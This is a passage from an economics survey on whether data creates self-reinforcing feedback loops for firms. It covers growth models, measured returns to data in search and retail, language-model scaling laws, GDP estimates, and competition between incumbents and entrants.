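Under Proposition 3, a firm still produces when the price of its goods is zero, for the data alone, as long as *B* is positive. If *a* is 0.4 and each delivery yields £1 of data, the company would make about 40% as many free deliveries as it would at £4 each if the data were worthless. This is *data barter*, in which customers exchange their data for the service. Many free phone apps work this way.

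In the model, the firm takes the price as given, and that price is exactly zero only at particular parameter values, whereas an app developer chooses to charge nothing. Partial barter, in which customers get a lower price in exchange for their data, applies more widely, because almost any sale produces some data and competition should lead firms to pass part of its value on to customers. Farboodi and Veldkamp's review cites Whole Foods, where shoppers who link their purchases to an Amazon Prime account receive 5 or 10% off. Some of that discount may reward loyalty, so it may overstate what Amazon would pay for the data alone.

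Users barter their data for free services, which makes it harder to measure what those services are worth. Suppose someone values Facebook at $1,000 a year but puts the loss of privacy at $995. They would say they are willing to pay $5 for Facebook. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that the economy has provided a $1,000 service, for which the user paid $995 in data.

### Growth in the long run

The S-shape belongs to one newcomer among established firms. If every firm learns at once, the loop almost disappears.

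The reason is the price. In the model, each 1% rise in the industry's quality-adjusted output lowers the price by *γ* per cent. If all the firms improve together and ignore the future value of data, the data they generate is proportional to

$$A^{\frac{a(1-\gamma)}{1-a+a\gamma}}$$

With *a* at 0.4 and *γ* at 0.93, the value Farboodi and Veldkamp use, the amount of data generated rises by only 2% when every firm's quality doubles, but a single firm whose quality doubles generates 59% more. The loop in this model therefore mainly helps one firm gain on others.

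In the simulation of a whole economy, growth slows from the beginning. Good products are scarce at first, and their high price encourages even firms with little data to produce a lot, so they learn quickly. A single firm that enters later lacks this incentive because its established rivals have already driven the price down.

Proposition 4 contains the previous section's two conditions for endless growth. The first is that perfect foresight must make output infinite, and the proof is simple arithmetic. If output can never exceed some ceiling, it can't keep growing by a minimum percentage, however small. With a ceiling 30% above today's output, growth of 1% a year must end within about 26 years. Non-rivalry does not remove the ceiling, since copying data only makes it abundant, and even unlimited data leaves output below the ceiling.

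Loualiche (2020) discussed an early version of the model at a conference, in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, and asked why productivity should have a fixed ceiling. In a 1986 model by Paul Romer, each firm's investment raises the productivity that all firms can reach. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data only closes the gap between a firm's actual and potential productivity, and nothing raises the potential. Loualiche saw two ways to interpret the ceiling. If it is what firms could achieve with today's technology, data mostly helps them estimate demand, and growth unsurprisingly runs out. If it is a physical limit, like the speed of light, the model restricts growth much less, but economists would struggle to measure how far away the limit is.

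In the extension described earlier, using data for research removes the ceiling because improvements in quality accumulate. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that statisticians should count data used for research separately, as they already do with research spending. Separating it would be hard when, for example, a delivery company uses the same trip records to plan tomorrow's routes and to design a new service.

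### Does the market produce the right amount of data?

In the steady state of the main model, firms choose the same production and data trade as would a planner who wanted to make households as well off as possible (Proposition 5). Some firms in this version get more data per sale than others, and they sell some of it to the rest. The firms' choices match the planner's because prices reflect what goods and data are worth to society, and because the planner, too, can get new data only by producing goods. This holds even though data is non-rival and arises as a by-product, which might lead one to expect a market to handle it badly.

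This result depends on what *ι* represents. If selling data uses up real resources, the planner faces the same loss as the seller. But if the seller loses only its lead over a rival, the rival gains what the seller loses, and a planner would want more sharing than the market provides. The model also assumes that households don't mind being watched.

Data can also help a firm take customers from its rivals. Farboodi and Veldkamp represent this by letting a firm's quality depend on other firms' mistakes:

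$$A_i = M - e_i + b\bar{e}$$

Here $e_i$ is the firm's squared miss, $\bar{e}$ is the average across all firms, and *b* is between 0 and 1. (The June 2026 text has a minus sign before *b*, but its results require a plus.) Suppose better data lets every firm cut its squared miss by 0.1. If *b* is 0, average quality rises by 0.1. If *b* is 0.5, it rises by 0.05, and if *b* is 1, it does not rise at all, because rivals' losses cancel each firm's gain.

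A single firm is too small to affect the average, so it sees a gain of 0.1 in all three cases and invests accordingly. Firms use too much capital and produce too much data whenever *b* is above 0 (Proposition 6). The same records can serve both purposes. A delivery company may use its trip data to cut fuel use, which benefits society, and also to help its sales staff decide which of a rival's customers to call.

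The proposition does not give the size of *b*. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) provide some evidence that the problem is real. In their study of the data economy, they estimate welfare benefits of only 0.3–1.4%, partly because firms produce too much information.

### Models that give data another role

Economists have modelled other uses of data besides prediction. *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, a review by Veldkamp and Chung, also covers innovation and matching, such as matching workers with tasks. A model's conclusions about growth and policy depend largely on the role it gives to data.

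Jones and Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), let data raise productivity directly. A typical equation of this kind is

$$Y = LD^\eta$$

where *Y* is output, *L* labour, *D* the data of all consumers combined, and *η* is between 0 and 1. Returns to data diminish, but output has no ceiling, and because data is non-rival, every firm can use all of it. If the population doubles and each person supplies as much data as before, output per worker rises by a factor of $2^\eta$, or about 7% if *η* is 0.1.

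Jones and Tonetti are mainly concerned with who owns the data. They favour giving consumers the rights to it, because a firm that owns its customers' data may use it too freely itself while sharing too little of it with other firms.

Two related models put data into research instead. Both describe the number of products, *N*, with an equation of the form

$$N' = cN^pD^xL^{1-x}$$

where *N'* is the number of new products per period, *L* is now the number of researchers, *x* is the relative importance of data, and *c* is a constant. With constant *D* and *L*, this is the earlier growth equation, with the same exponent *p*.

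In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, *p* is below 1, so growth eventually stops unless the population grows. People also dislike giving up their data. As they get richer, the payment matters less to them, so each person supplies less. A poor economy can also face a growth trap, because people who buy little generate little data for research. The trap delays fast growth, and a planner can't avoid it either. Foreign aid for digital infrastructure can help, but only while a shortage of data is holding research back.

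Cong, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, set *p* to 1 and let firms use the same data in production as well as in research. Growth now continues with a constant population. All long-run growth comes from research because people settle on sharing a constant amount of data, which sustains a constant growth rate when used in research but only a constant level of output when used in production. People's concern for privacy, rather than the limits of forecasting, restricts data's contribution.

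The result holds only at one exact value of *p*. The model also implies that a country with twice as many people, each sharing the same amount of data, grows twice as fast. This is close to the prediction that Jones rejected in 1995.

The two research models also differ on whether firms use too much data. In *Knowledge Accumulation*, companies with market power use too little labour in research and compensate with too much data, so the remedy is to subsidise researchers' wages. In Cong and colleagues' later model, people sell too little data because existing firms pay them for it but nobody pays for the benefit to future firms. The models therefore don't establish in general whether a government should restrict data or encourage its supply.

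| Model | What data does | Long-run growth | Data use in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farboodi and Veldkamp | improves forecasts | none from data alone | efficient, but too much if it takes rivals' customers |
| Jones and Tonetti | raises productivity directly | depends on population growth | too little sharing if firms own it |
| *Knowledge Accumulation* | feeds research | depends on population growth | too much |
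| Cong and colleagues | feeds research and production | continues with a constant population | too little |

In an older group of models, the loop runs through the whole economy, and no firm needs to own any data. In *Uncertainty Traps* (2017), by Fajgelbaum, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, firms learn about the state of the economy from one another's investments. When firms are unsure, they postpone investing, which leaves them less to learn from and keeps them unsure. A short shock can therefore turn into a long slump.

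In models of uncertainty traps, information is a public good. A firm that waits can still learn from those that invest, so no firm has reason to invest just to gain information. Farboodi and Veldkamp's firm keeps its data and can sell it, so it may produce too much instead of waiting. An uncertainty trap holds back all firms together, unlike a data trap, which holds back one firm while its rivals prosper.

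### Price-taking and a fixed *z*

Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that each firm is too small to affect the price of its goods. This is reasonable for a newcomer, but not for the dominant firm that the loop is supposed to create. If a single firm supplies its whole market, its growth pushes the price down, so the formula for an industry that improves together applies to that one firm. With *a* at 0.4 and *γ* at 0.5, doubling its quality raises its data by 19%, instead of 59% at a fixed price. The loop therefore weakens as the firm comes to dominate its market. A large firm might also set its price to keep data from its rivals, which a model of price-takers can't show.

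The market for data has the same problem. Loualiche pointed out that firms in the model buy data in a competitive market, yet a few companies hold much of the data that others want. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp argue in *Data Sales and Data Dilution* that even the sole seller of a dataset may have little power over its price, because the data is worth less to a buyer if others have it too, and the seller can't credibly promise not to sell more copies later. Subscriptions restore the seller's power. So even with a single seller, price-taking may describe one-off sales reasonably well but subscriptions poorly.

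The other doubtful assumption is that *z* is fixed. Loualiche called this kind of data accumulation passive, because the firm decides how much to produce but not how much to record. Suppose a tracking system costs £100,000 a year and doubles the data from each parcel, and that this extra data is worth 5p a parcel. The system pays for itself only above two million parcels a year. A company with ten million parcels buys it and one with a million does not, so the larger company gets twenty times as much data from ten times as many parcels. Farboodi and Veldkamp agree that letting firms choose how much to record would strengthen the loop, but they keep *z* fixed for simplicity.

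Repetition has the opposite effect. In the model, each data point has an independent error, so the millionth adds as much precision as the first. A company that delivers to the same street every day records the same roadworks each time, so its records share their errors. Its effective *z* falls as it grows, unless it expands into new streets. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

Loualiche also asked for evidence of the model's main mechanism, and of data traps in particular. The June 2026 version adds a calibration to American data but still has no direct test for traps. Such a test would have to show that a lack of data keeps firms small, rather than a lack of customers, money or good managers.

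## Measured returns to data

A direct test of the loop would measure whether a firm's sales give it more data, whether the data improve its product, and whether the better product increases sales. Most researchers have measured one link at a time, usually the one from data to a better forecast or product. The effect of that improvement on sales is harder to measure because customers choose a firm for many reasons.

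### Forecasts at Amazon

A retailer can collect more sales data by selling more products or by selling the same products for longer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared the two using Amazon's own sales records. In theory, the relative error of a sales forecast should shrink in line with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

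where *N* is the number of products and *T* is the number of periods a product has been on sale. In practice, longer histories made Amazon's forecasts more accurate, but more products made almost no difference.

The formula suggests a reason. If the two terms matter equally, the sum for a retailer with 10,000 products and 100 weeks of history is 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.11. Quadrupling the number of products cuts the sum by 5%, while quadrupling the history cuts it by 45%. For a shop with 20 products and the same history, quadrupling the range would cut the sum by 35%. Amazon sells so many products that the first term is almost zero, so its records can't show whether a wider range would help a small shop.

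This result fits poorly with the idea of a data feedback loop. A large retailer does not accumulate weeks of data any faster than a small one, so a rival that starts selling the same product on the same day builds up an equally long history. A large retailer sells more of each product per week, which may make each week more informative, but comparing *N* and *T* does not isolate that effect. The study also does not measure whether more accurate forecasts led Amazon to sell or earn more. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time, which is one reason to want similar evidence from other retailers.

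### Search results

Search engines learn from clicks. If most people who enter a phrase skip the top result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Common phrases generate plenty of clicks, so a shortage of data should matter most for rare phrases.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied how user data affected the results of Cliqz, a small, privacy-oriented search engine. For certain types of search phrase, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's, leaving personalised results aside. The overall gap in quality came from rare phrases, which made up 74% of the traffic. When Klein and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data it used, more data about rare phrases improved the results.

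Only the data changed in the experiment, so it is unusually clean evidence that data itself can improve a product. Klein and colleagues had human assessors rate the search results, so the finding does not depend on who clicked. But the experiment did not test whether better results would have brought Cliqz more users.

Schäfer and Sapi studied Yahoo search logs in *Complementarities in learning from data*. Results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had more data on the people searching. Data about a phrase and data about users can therefore make each other more valuable, an effect that a model with a single stock of data leaves out.

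Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the shape of the returns-to-data curve at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They took 43,991 phrases that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year and tracked them over the next year. They measured quality by the *click-through rate*, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

Some search phrases are easier to answer than others, so Allcott and colleagues compared each phrase with itself over time. But the people who enter a phrase also change. Early searchers for a news event click to read the story, while later ones may only want to check the date, so click-through rates tended to fall even as Bing improved its results. To account for this, they counted only the changes in click-through rate that followed from a new top result. They assumed that search data affects clicks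 only through the results Bing shows and their order.

They fitted the equation

$$r = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta} - 1}{1 - \theta}$$

where *r* is the click-through rate and *n* is the number of earlier searches for the phrase. With *θ* at 0 this is a straight line, and with *θ* at 1 it is a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of *n* adds the same amount. If *θ* is above 1, the curve has a ceiling. The estimate was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, so the curve is close to logarithmic. The table applies their estimates.

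| Earlier searches | Total gain since the first search (percentage points) | Gain per extra search since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.0002 |

Each search adds almost 90% less to the click-through rate than it did one row earlier, but the rate shows no sign of a plateau within this range. The curve must flatten eventually because a click-through rate can't exceed 100%, but the records don't show where. The engine with the most searches keeps a small lead in quality. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

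Other estimates are similar. Going from 1 to 5,000 searches adds 3–5 points in Schäfer and Sapi's figures, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches adds about 2 points in an earlier study by He and colleagues (2017), compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve.

The estimate for Google's data extends the curve beyond most of the observations, because new phrases rarely become very popular. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, although the results were similar when they let Bing learn about one phrase from searches for another. Microsoft supplied the logs. Three of the five researchers had worked for its research division, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft would probably have preferred to see larger returns to data, because they would strengthen its case for access to Google's data.

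### Do better results bring more users?

Allcott and colleagues also measured whether quality affects which engine people use. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, almost all of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They offered one group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, after which people in the group chose an engine freely. For some of these people, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so the best ones came last.

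People who saw the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share was only 3.4 percentage points lower among them than among people who saw the normal order. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as nine points. Reversing the results is a crude change, and users would presumably respond less to a 1.3-point difference in click-through rate. Allcott and colleagues also cite a 2024 court ruling on internal Google experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue.

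They then combined the two links in a simulation in which quality affected market share, market share affected the amount of data, and data affected quality. The loop made changes in market share only about 1% larger. If something else moved ten percentage points of the market from one engine to the other, the loop would move about another tenth of a point. The loop's effect stayed small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed.

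The experiment followed people for only about two months after the first survey, and the simulation leaves out word of mouth, which would strengthen the loop. Even so, one would expect a strong loop in search, because every use produces data that the engine can learn from automatically. Instead, more data improves quality only slightly, and better quality may do even less to attract users.

### Firms with more data

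Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Every contract brought money and a prestigious customer, but some agencies had many more surveillance cameras than others and so could provide much more video. Comparing these data-rich contracts with data-poor ones separates the effect of the data from the effect of the money. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-poor ones.

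This suggests that data can help a firm create new products, as in the models where data is an input to research. However, the video came from the state, so the study does not test whether a firm can start the loop with data from its own sales. The study also counts software products without measuring what customers paid for them. Agencies with many cameras may also have been more demanding customers, and taught the companies something that was not in the video.

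Studies of data-driven management cover more industries but have weaker designs. In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim (2011) surveyed 179 large listed American firms. Firms that relied more on data to make decisions had output and productivity 5–6% higher than expected from their other investments. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey more than 30,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that used predictive analytics sold up to $918,000 more than similar plants that did not. The gain appeared only in plants that also had a lot of information technology, educated workers, or production designed to flow efficiently.

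That condition matters more for the feedback loop than the size of the gain. If a delivery company has nobody who can change the routes, it gains nothing by doubling its trip records. These studies compare firms that use data with firms that don't, so they can't show how much a firm gains by going from a large stock of data to a larger one.

### A test for diminishing gains from AI

Research on artificial intelligence has the same gap. Agyekum (2026) reviews several firm-level studies in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* One of them, by Babina and colleagues, used employees' skills to measure firms' investment in AI. It found that AI helped firms grow, mainly through new products, and that larger firms gained the most. Agyekum points out that none of these studies estimates whether the returns to AI rise, fall or stay constant as firms use it more. Economists who apply the average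 gain of early adopters to all other firms are in effect assuming that returns stay constant.

Agyekum's framework would test that assumption on Canadian firms. It measures each firm's exposure to generative AI by how much of its 2019–2021 payroll went to occupations whose tasks the technology can do. These payrolls predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so later success with AI can't have caused the exposure. The framework then compares each firm's exposure with the change in its productivity between 2019–2022 and 2023–2025.

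The main test fits one straight line to firms with below-median exposure and another to the rest. If the second line is less steep, the gains diminish as exposure rises. A second test fits a curve to all the firms, and a third divides them into five groups by exposure and checks whether the gain from each group to the next gets smaller.

Gains could diminish because fewer extra firms adopt AI as exposure rises, or because each additional adopter benefits less. The framework separates these by dividing a more exposed group's extra productivity by its extra adoption. If one group has 10 percentage points more adopters than the group below it and 1% higher productivity, the extra adopters gained about 10% each. If the next group up also has 10 points more adopters but only 0.5% higher productivity, its extra adopters gained about 5% each.

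Agyekum's results come from 20,000 artificial firms, with no estimates for real ones. Agyekum built a diminishing effect into the firms' records to see whether the tests would find it. The estimated difference in slope was −0.010, compared with a true value of −0.014, and the test detected the effect in 93% of repeated simulations. The simulations also showed that a common check for differences between firms before AI arrived raised false alarms far too often when there were only about 40 industries. These results show that the method can work, but they are not evidence that AI's gains diminish in real firms.

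Even with real data, the framework would measure returns to AI rather than to data, because a firm can use a chatbot heavily without storing any records of its own. The part most relevant to the data feedback loop is a separate test of whether gains level off in the years after a firm adopts AI, since a strong loop should keep them growing for longer.

### Scaling laws

Machine learning provides more regular measurements than firms do, because researchers can train the same kind of program on ever larger datasets and record its error each time. The error usually follows a *scaling law*:

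$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here *L* is the error on examples the program has not seen, *D* is the amount of training data, and *B* and *b* are constants. *E* is the error that no amount of data can remove. When a program predicts the next word of a text, some error remains because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

The best-known estimates for language models come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered some of its results from a chart and refitted its equation. The table compares the two sets of estimates for a model so large that its size doesn't limit its performance. A token is a word or part of a word.

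| Training data (tokens) | Error, Hoffmann and colleagues | Error, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| 10 trillion | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

In the first version, *b* is 0.28, and each doubling of the data removes 18% of the error above the floor. In the second, *b* is 0.37, and each doubling removes 22%. Wright's aircraft curve has almost the same rate of improvement, but no floor. Comparing the two versions raises the same difficulty as comparing the growth equations. They differ by less than 3% up to a trillion tokens, but at ten trillion the first has more than twice as much error above its floor.

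Both fits describe training methods from 2022 or earlier. Developers now get more from the same data, so the levels in the table are out of date, although the general shape has held up better. A scaling law describes the effect of changing only the data. Cunningham and colleagues treat improvements in the method separately, as algorithmic efficiency.

In the model of driver-hours, each doubling of the observations halves the error that data can remove. Language programs improve much more slowly, probably because text contains a huge number of patterns, many of them rare. A program keeps encountering new ones, much as a search engine keeps receiving new phrases. Extra data remains useful for longer when the task is more varied.

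### From lower error to profit

A firm's profit need not rise in proportion to the fall in its prediction error. Suppose the delivery company's forecast for a district misses by 8 parcels on a typical day, and better data cuts that to 6. Each van has room for 10 extra parcels, so the company sends the same vans as before and saves nothing. If the error later falls from 6 to 4, the company might be able to use smaller vans, so the same improvement in accuracy could save a lot of money.

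The error in a scaling law is an average over everything the program predicts, including much that no customer cares about. In the search experiment, even a change that users noticed had little effect on market share. If every firm's forecasts improve together, competition may pass the gains on to customers as lower prices instead of raising the firms' profits.

A small fall in error can also be worth disproportionately more to a firm. A delivery company that is late with one parcel in 50 may be unable to sell a guaranteed delivery time, but could sell one if it were late with only one in 500. So a scaling law can describe precisely how accuracy improves with data without predicting how much the firm will earn from the improvement.

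### What data adds to GDP

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate the value of data for the whole American economy by fitting their model to economic statistics. The main quantity they need, firms' stock of knowledge, does not appear in official statistics, so they infer it from the accuracy of firms' sales forecasts.

Many listed companies publish sales forecasts. Farboodi and Veldkamp take the gap between forecast and actual sales, divide it by the average of the two, and square the result. A company that forecasts $110 million and sells $90 million has an error of 20%, or 0.04 when squared. The average squared error across companies fell over the sample period, which Farboodi and Veldkamp model as growth in knowledge.

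The next step converts accuracy into output. In the calibrated model, quality equals

$$1.18 - 1.90 \times \text{expected squared error}$$

For illustration, if a typical miss shrinks from 30% to 20%, quality rises by 9%, and a further fall to 10% adds 5%. The factor of 1.90 comes indirectly from a survey experiment by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2023), *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, in which firms in New Zealand cut investment by 7.5% when their uncertainty about the whole economy rose by one percentage point. Farboodi and Veldkamp apply the figure to American firms' uncertainty about how best to produce, which is a considerable stretch for one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

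Farboodi and Veldkamp calculate how much less firms would be worth if they received no new data for one year. The difference is the value of the data that customers supplied that year. GDP misses this value because of data barter. They conclude that American GDP should have been 3–6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018.

They also calculate the opposite case, in which firms have no data. GDP would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018. With unlimited data, as described earlier, it would have been almost 30% higher in 2003 and 12% higher in 2018. The data firms had therefore contributed more to GDP in 2018 than in 2003, and they had less to gain from adding more. Measured from no data to unlimited data, firms had achieved about 29% of the possible gain in GDP in 2003 and 65% in 2018.

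The estimates depend heavily on attributing smaller forecast errors to data. Errors could also shrink because business became more predictable, but Farboodi and Veldkamp checked this and found that companies' earnings had become more volatile. Better software is another possible cause, and it is harder to rule out. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that it doesn't distort the value of data, because they define a unit of data by how much it improves a forecast. That definition works for valuing accuracy, but the GDP estimate also requires the accuracy to come from data that customers supplied in exchange for lower prices. If a company buys a better forecasting program, it pays in money, and GDP already includes the purchase.

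The sample may also be misleading, because it contains only listed companies that choose to publish forecasts, and managers sometimes publish cautious forecasts that they expect to beat. The average miss can therefore change when managers change what they tell investors.

Another input is a government estimate that American firms invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003. Farboodi and Veldkamp give this as 0.25% of GDP, but GDP that year was roughly $11.5 trillion, so the share was about 0.6%. If the error entered the calculation, it should mostly affect the early years, because they report that the input's influence fades almost entirely within five years.

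Their comparison with accounting practice also describes the rules inaccurately. In one passage they write that accounting rules spread the cost of data over three years, a loss of 30% a year, and in another that the rules spread it over 15 years, or 6.6% a year. Neither is a general accounting rule. Under American accounting standards, a firm spreads the cost of a purchased intangible asset over its expected useful life. The two periods look more like tax rules, which set 15 years for most intangibles that come with the purchase of a business and three years for off-the-shelf software. The finding that a fixed rate undervalues data by about 50% therefore applies to the 6.6% rate they chose, not to general accounting practice.

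The 3–6% estimate is best read as what the model implies if forecast errors are a good measure of knowledge. It suggests that the missing value is too large to ignore, but it isn't a test of the feedback loop, because the model assumes that output generates data and that better forecasts raise output.

### Evidence for the whole loop

Groh, Pfäuti and Saidi (2024), in *Monetary Policy and Business Cycles in the Data Economy*, looked for signs of the loop in how firms respond to booms and recessions. They used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of each American firm's employees were data analysts, data engineers, data scientists or database administrators. Among firms with any such staff, those with a larger share tended to gain market share in booms. When firms with no data staff were included, data-intensive firms tended to lose market share in booms.

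Groh and colleagues use their model to offer an explanation for the difference. Suppose a boom adds one unit to every firm's productivity. A firm that starts at 10 improves by 10%, while a data-rich firm that starts at 20 improves by only 5%, so the data-rich firm should lose market share. A strong enough feedback loop reverses this, because the data-rich firm's extra output generates more data, which raises its productivity again. Since only firms that use data can have a loop, Groh and colleagues conclude that the loop is relatively strong among those firms.

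The evidence is indirect. Firms with many data staff may simply sell products, such as advertising, that people buy more of in good times. Firms with no data staff may be common in even more cyclical industries, such as construction. The share of data staff measures how much a firm spends on using data, not how much data it has. Groh and colleagues also found that data-intensive firms change their investment more when interest rates change, but in their model this happens with or without a feedback loop.

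So no study here measures the full loop, in which a firm's sales increase its data and that data then increases its sales. The table shows how much of the loop each study covers.

| Study | What it measures | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bajari and colleagues | effect of longer sales histories on forecasts | effect of forecasts on sales |
| Klein and colleagues | effect of data on search results | effect of results on the number of users |
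| Schäfer and Sapi | effect of data on search results | effect of results on the number of users |
| Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman | effect of government data on new software | whether sales generate useful data |
| Allcott and colleagues | effects of data on results and of results on market share | links the two by simulation |
| Groh and colleagues | market shares of data-intensive firms over the business cycle | infers the loop from a model |
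| Farboodi and Veldkamp | fall in firms' forecast errors | assumes both directions of the loop |

Allcott and colleagues come closest to measuring the feedback loop, and they find that it is very weak. Levitt and colleagues studied a car plant that kept detailed records and improved rapidly, but their study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the records.

### Does data always compound?

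Some writers treat increasing returns as inherent to data. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Structural Dissolution*, argue that when an AI system learns from its own use, each unit of activity adds more value than the one before, because it produces output and also improves the system. They add that a rival with a better model can't displace a firm that has years of data from its field. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, makes the milder claim that learning from data and use creates the possibility of increasing returns. Neither claim is based on measured returns to data.

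Li and Zhao show that activity has two benefits, but not that the benefits grow. On the Bing curve, every search serves a user and improves later results, but the improvement from one search is hundreds of times smaller after 1,000 searches than after the first few. For data to compound at a steady rate, a 1% rise in data has to improve products and increase business enough to generate at least another 1%. On that curve, 1% more data raises Bing's average click-through rate by only about 0.04%. A 1% rise in the click-through rate would therefore have to bring in about 25% more searches, but reversing the order of the results lowered Bing's market share by only a few points.

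Returns may be higher for a firm with almost no data, which is on a steeper part of the curve than Bing. They may also be higher when a firm uses data to make new products, as the Chinese companies did with their video, instead of refining an old one. Zeytoon-Nejad's "possibility" is therefore reasonable, and a young firm could go through a period of increasing returns like the one in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. But the studies that trace a curve, from Amazon's sales histories to search results and language models, all find that each extra unit of data adds less than the one before.

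## Competition between firms that learn from their customers

A small firm may not catch up with a large one even if the gains from data diminish. The small firm has to win customers before it can collect their data, and customers have little reason to choose a worse product. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model can't show how this competition ends, because each firm in it takes the market price as given. Other economists have modelled rivals that respond to each other when deciding how hard to compete for customers.

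### An entrant that pays for its data

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) study an incumbent and an entrant that compete over an unlimited number of periods. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to each customer. The basic value *s* does not depend on data, while the learning function *f* rises with *N*, the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, usually up to a ceiling. Each period, both firms set a price and all customers buy the product that offers more value for money. Either firm may charge less than its costs to win customers and their data.

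One firm therefore serves the whole market. In equilibrium, it is the firm with the higher value of

$$s + (1-\delta)\left[f(N) + \delta f(N+1) + \delta^2 f(N+2) + \cdots\right]$$

where *δ* now stands for the value today of £1 received one period later. The formula gives the average value of a firm's product if the firm wins every period from now on, with more weight on earlier periods. A firm can therefore win even if its product is worse today.

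Suppose the two basic products are equally good, *δ* is 0.9, and each period of sales adds £1 to a product's value. The incumbent has already reached its ceiling of £4. The entrant has never had a customer, but its ceiling is £8, perhaps because it has a better algorithm. Learning adds £4 on average to the incumbent's product and £5.13 to the entrant's, so the entrant wins. The incumbent is willing to sell at cost, so the entrant has to charge less to make up for a product that is £4 worse at first. It loses £4 on each customer in the first period, £3 in the second, £2 in the third and £1 in the fourth. It breaks even in the fifth period, and from the ninth it earns £4 per customer each period. Together, these losses and profits are worth £11.26 per customer today.

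The incumbent keeps its market if the entrant values future profit less. With *δ* at 0.8, learning adds an average of only £3.33 to the entrant's product. The incumbent is also safer if the entrant's ceiling is no higher than its own. If both ceilings are £4 and *δ* is 0.9, learning adds an average of £3.10 to the entrant's product, so its basic product must be about 90p better to win, even though the incumbent's lead is worth £4 today.

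The entrant also needs £10 per customer to cover its early losses. In the model, everyone knows both learning functions, so a lender could tell that the investment would pay off. Real lenders have only the entrant's early records and can't tell from them whether its ceiling is £8 or £4. If its ceiling were £4, with an equally good basic product and the same prices, the entrant would never recover the money.

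A firm's distance from the steep part of its learning curve can matter more than how much data it has. Suppose data is useless until a firm has enough to find a pattern. An incumbent that has sold for ten periods and needs 20 periods of data is further from a better product than an entrant that has sold for none and needs five. If two firms have identical curves, a technology that moves both closer to the steep part helps the leader, whose advantage then starts sooner. Once both are on the steep part, moving them closer to the ceiling helps the follower, because the leader's advantage ends sooner.

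### Efficient for society, less good for customers

In this baseline model, the firm whose product creates the most value over time wins, so the outcome is efficient. Customers in the example think only about the current period, but the entrant's low prices lead them to choose the product that will create more value over time. The entrant creates £11.26 more value per customer than the incumbent would, which equals its profit.

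Customers gain nothing from the entrant's improvements. In every period they get the same value for money as if they bought from the incumbent at cost, and the entrant keeps the rest. Further learning by the winner can even make customers worse off, because a rival with less chance of winning offers smaller discounts. This result comes partly from assuming that all customers want the same thing, which lets the winner charge for its whole advantage. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to receive some of the gain in a more general model.

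Efficiency also depends on firms being able to cut their prices. If both products are free, customers choose the one that is better today. The entrant's product is £4 worse, so nobody chooses it and it never improves. The wrong firm can also win when competition ends after a known number of periods, because the firms' bids no longer reflect the full value of what they would learn.

### Learning from all customers or from one

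The example assumes *across-user learning*, in which a firm uses data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone. Google Maps predicts traffic this way. In *within-user learning*, a firm uses each customer's data to improve the product for that customer. Google's Nest thermostat, for example, learns what temperature a household likes.

Within-user learning creates a *switching cost*, a loss that a customer suffers by changing supplier. Suppose two thermostats are equally good and cost the same, and each year of use adds £1 to a thermostat's yearly value, up to £4. A household that switches has to train the new device from the beginning. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, switching costs the household £3.44 after one year of use, £6.15 after two, £8.05 after three and £9.05 after four.

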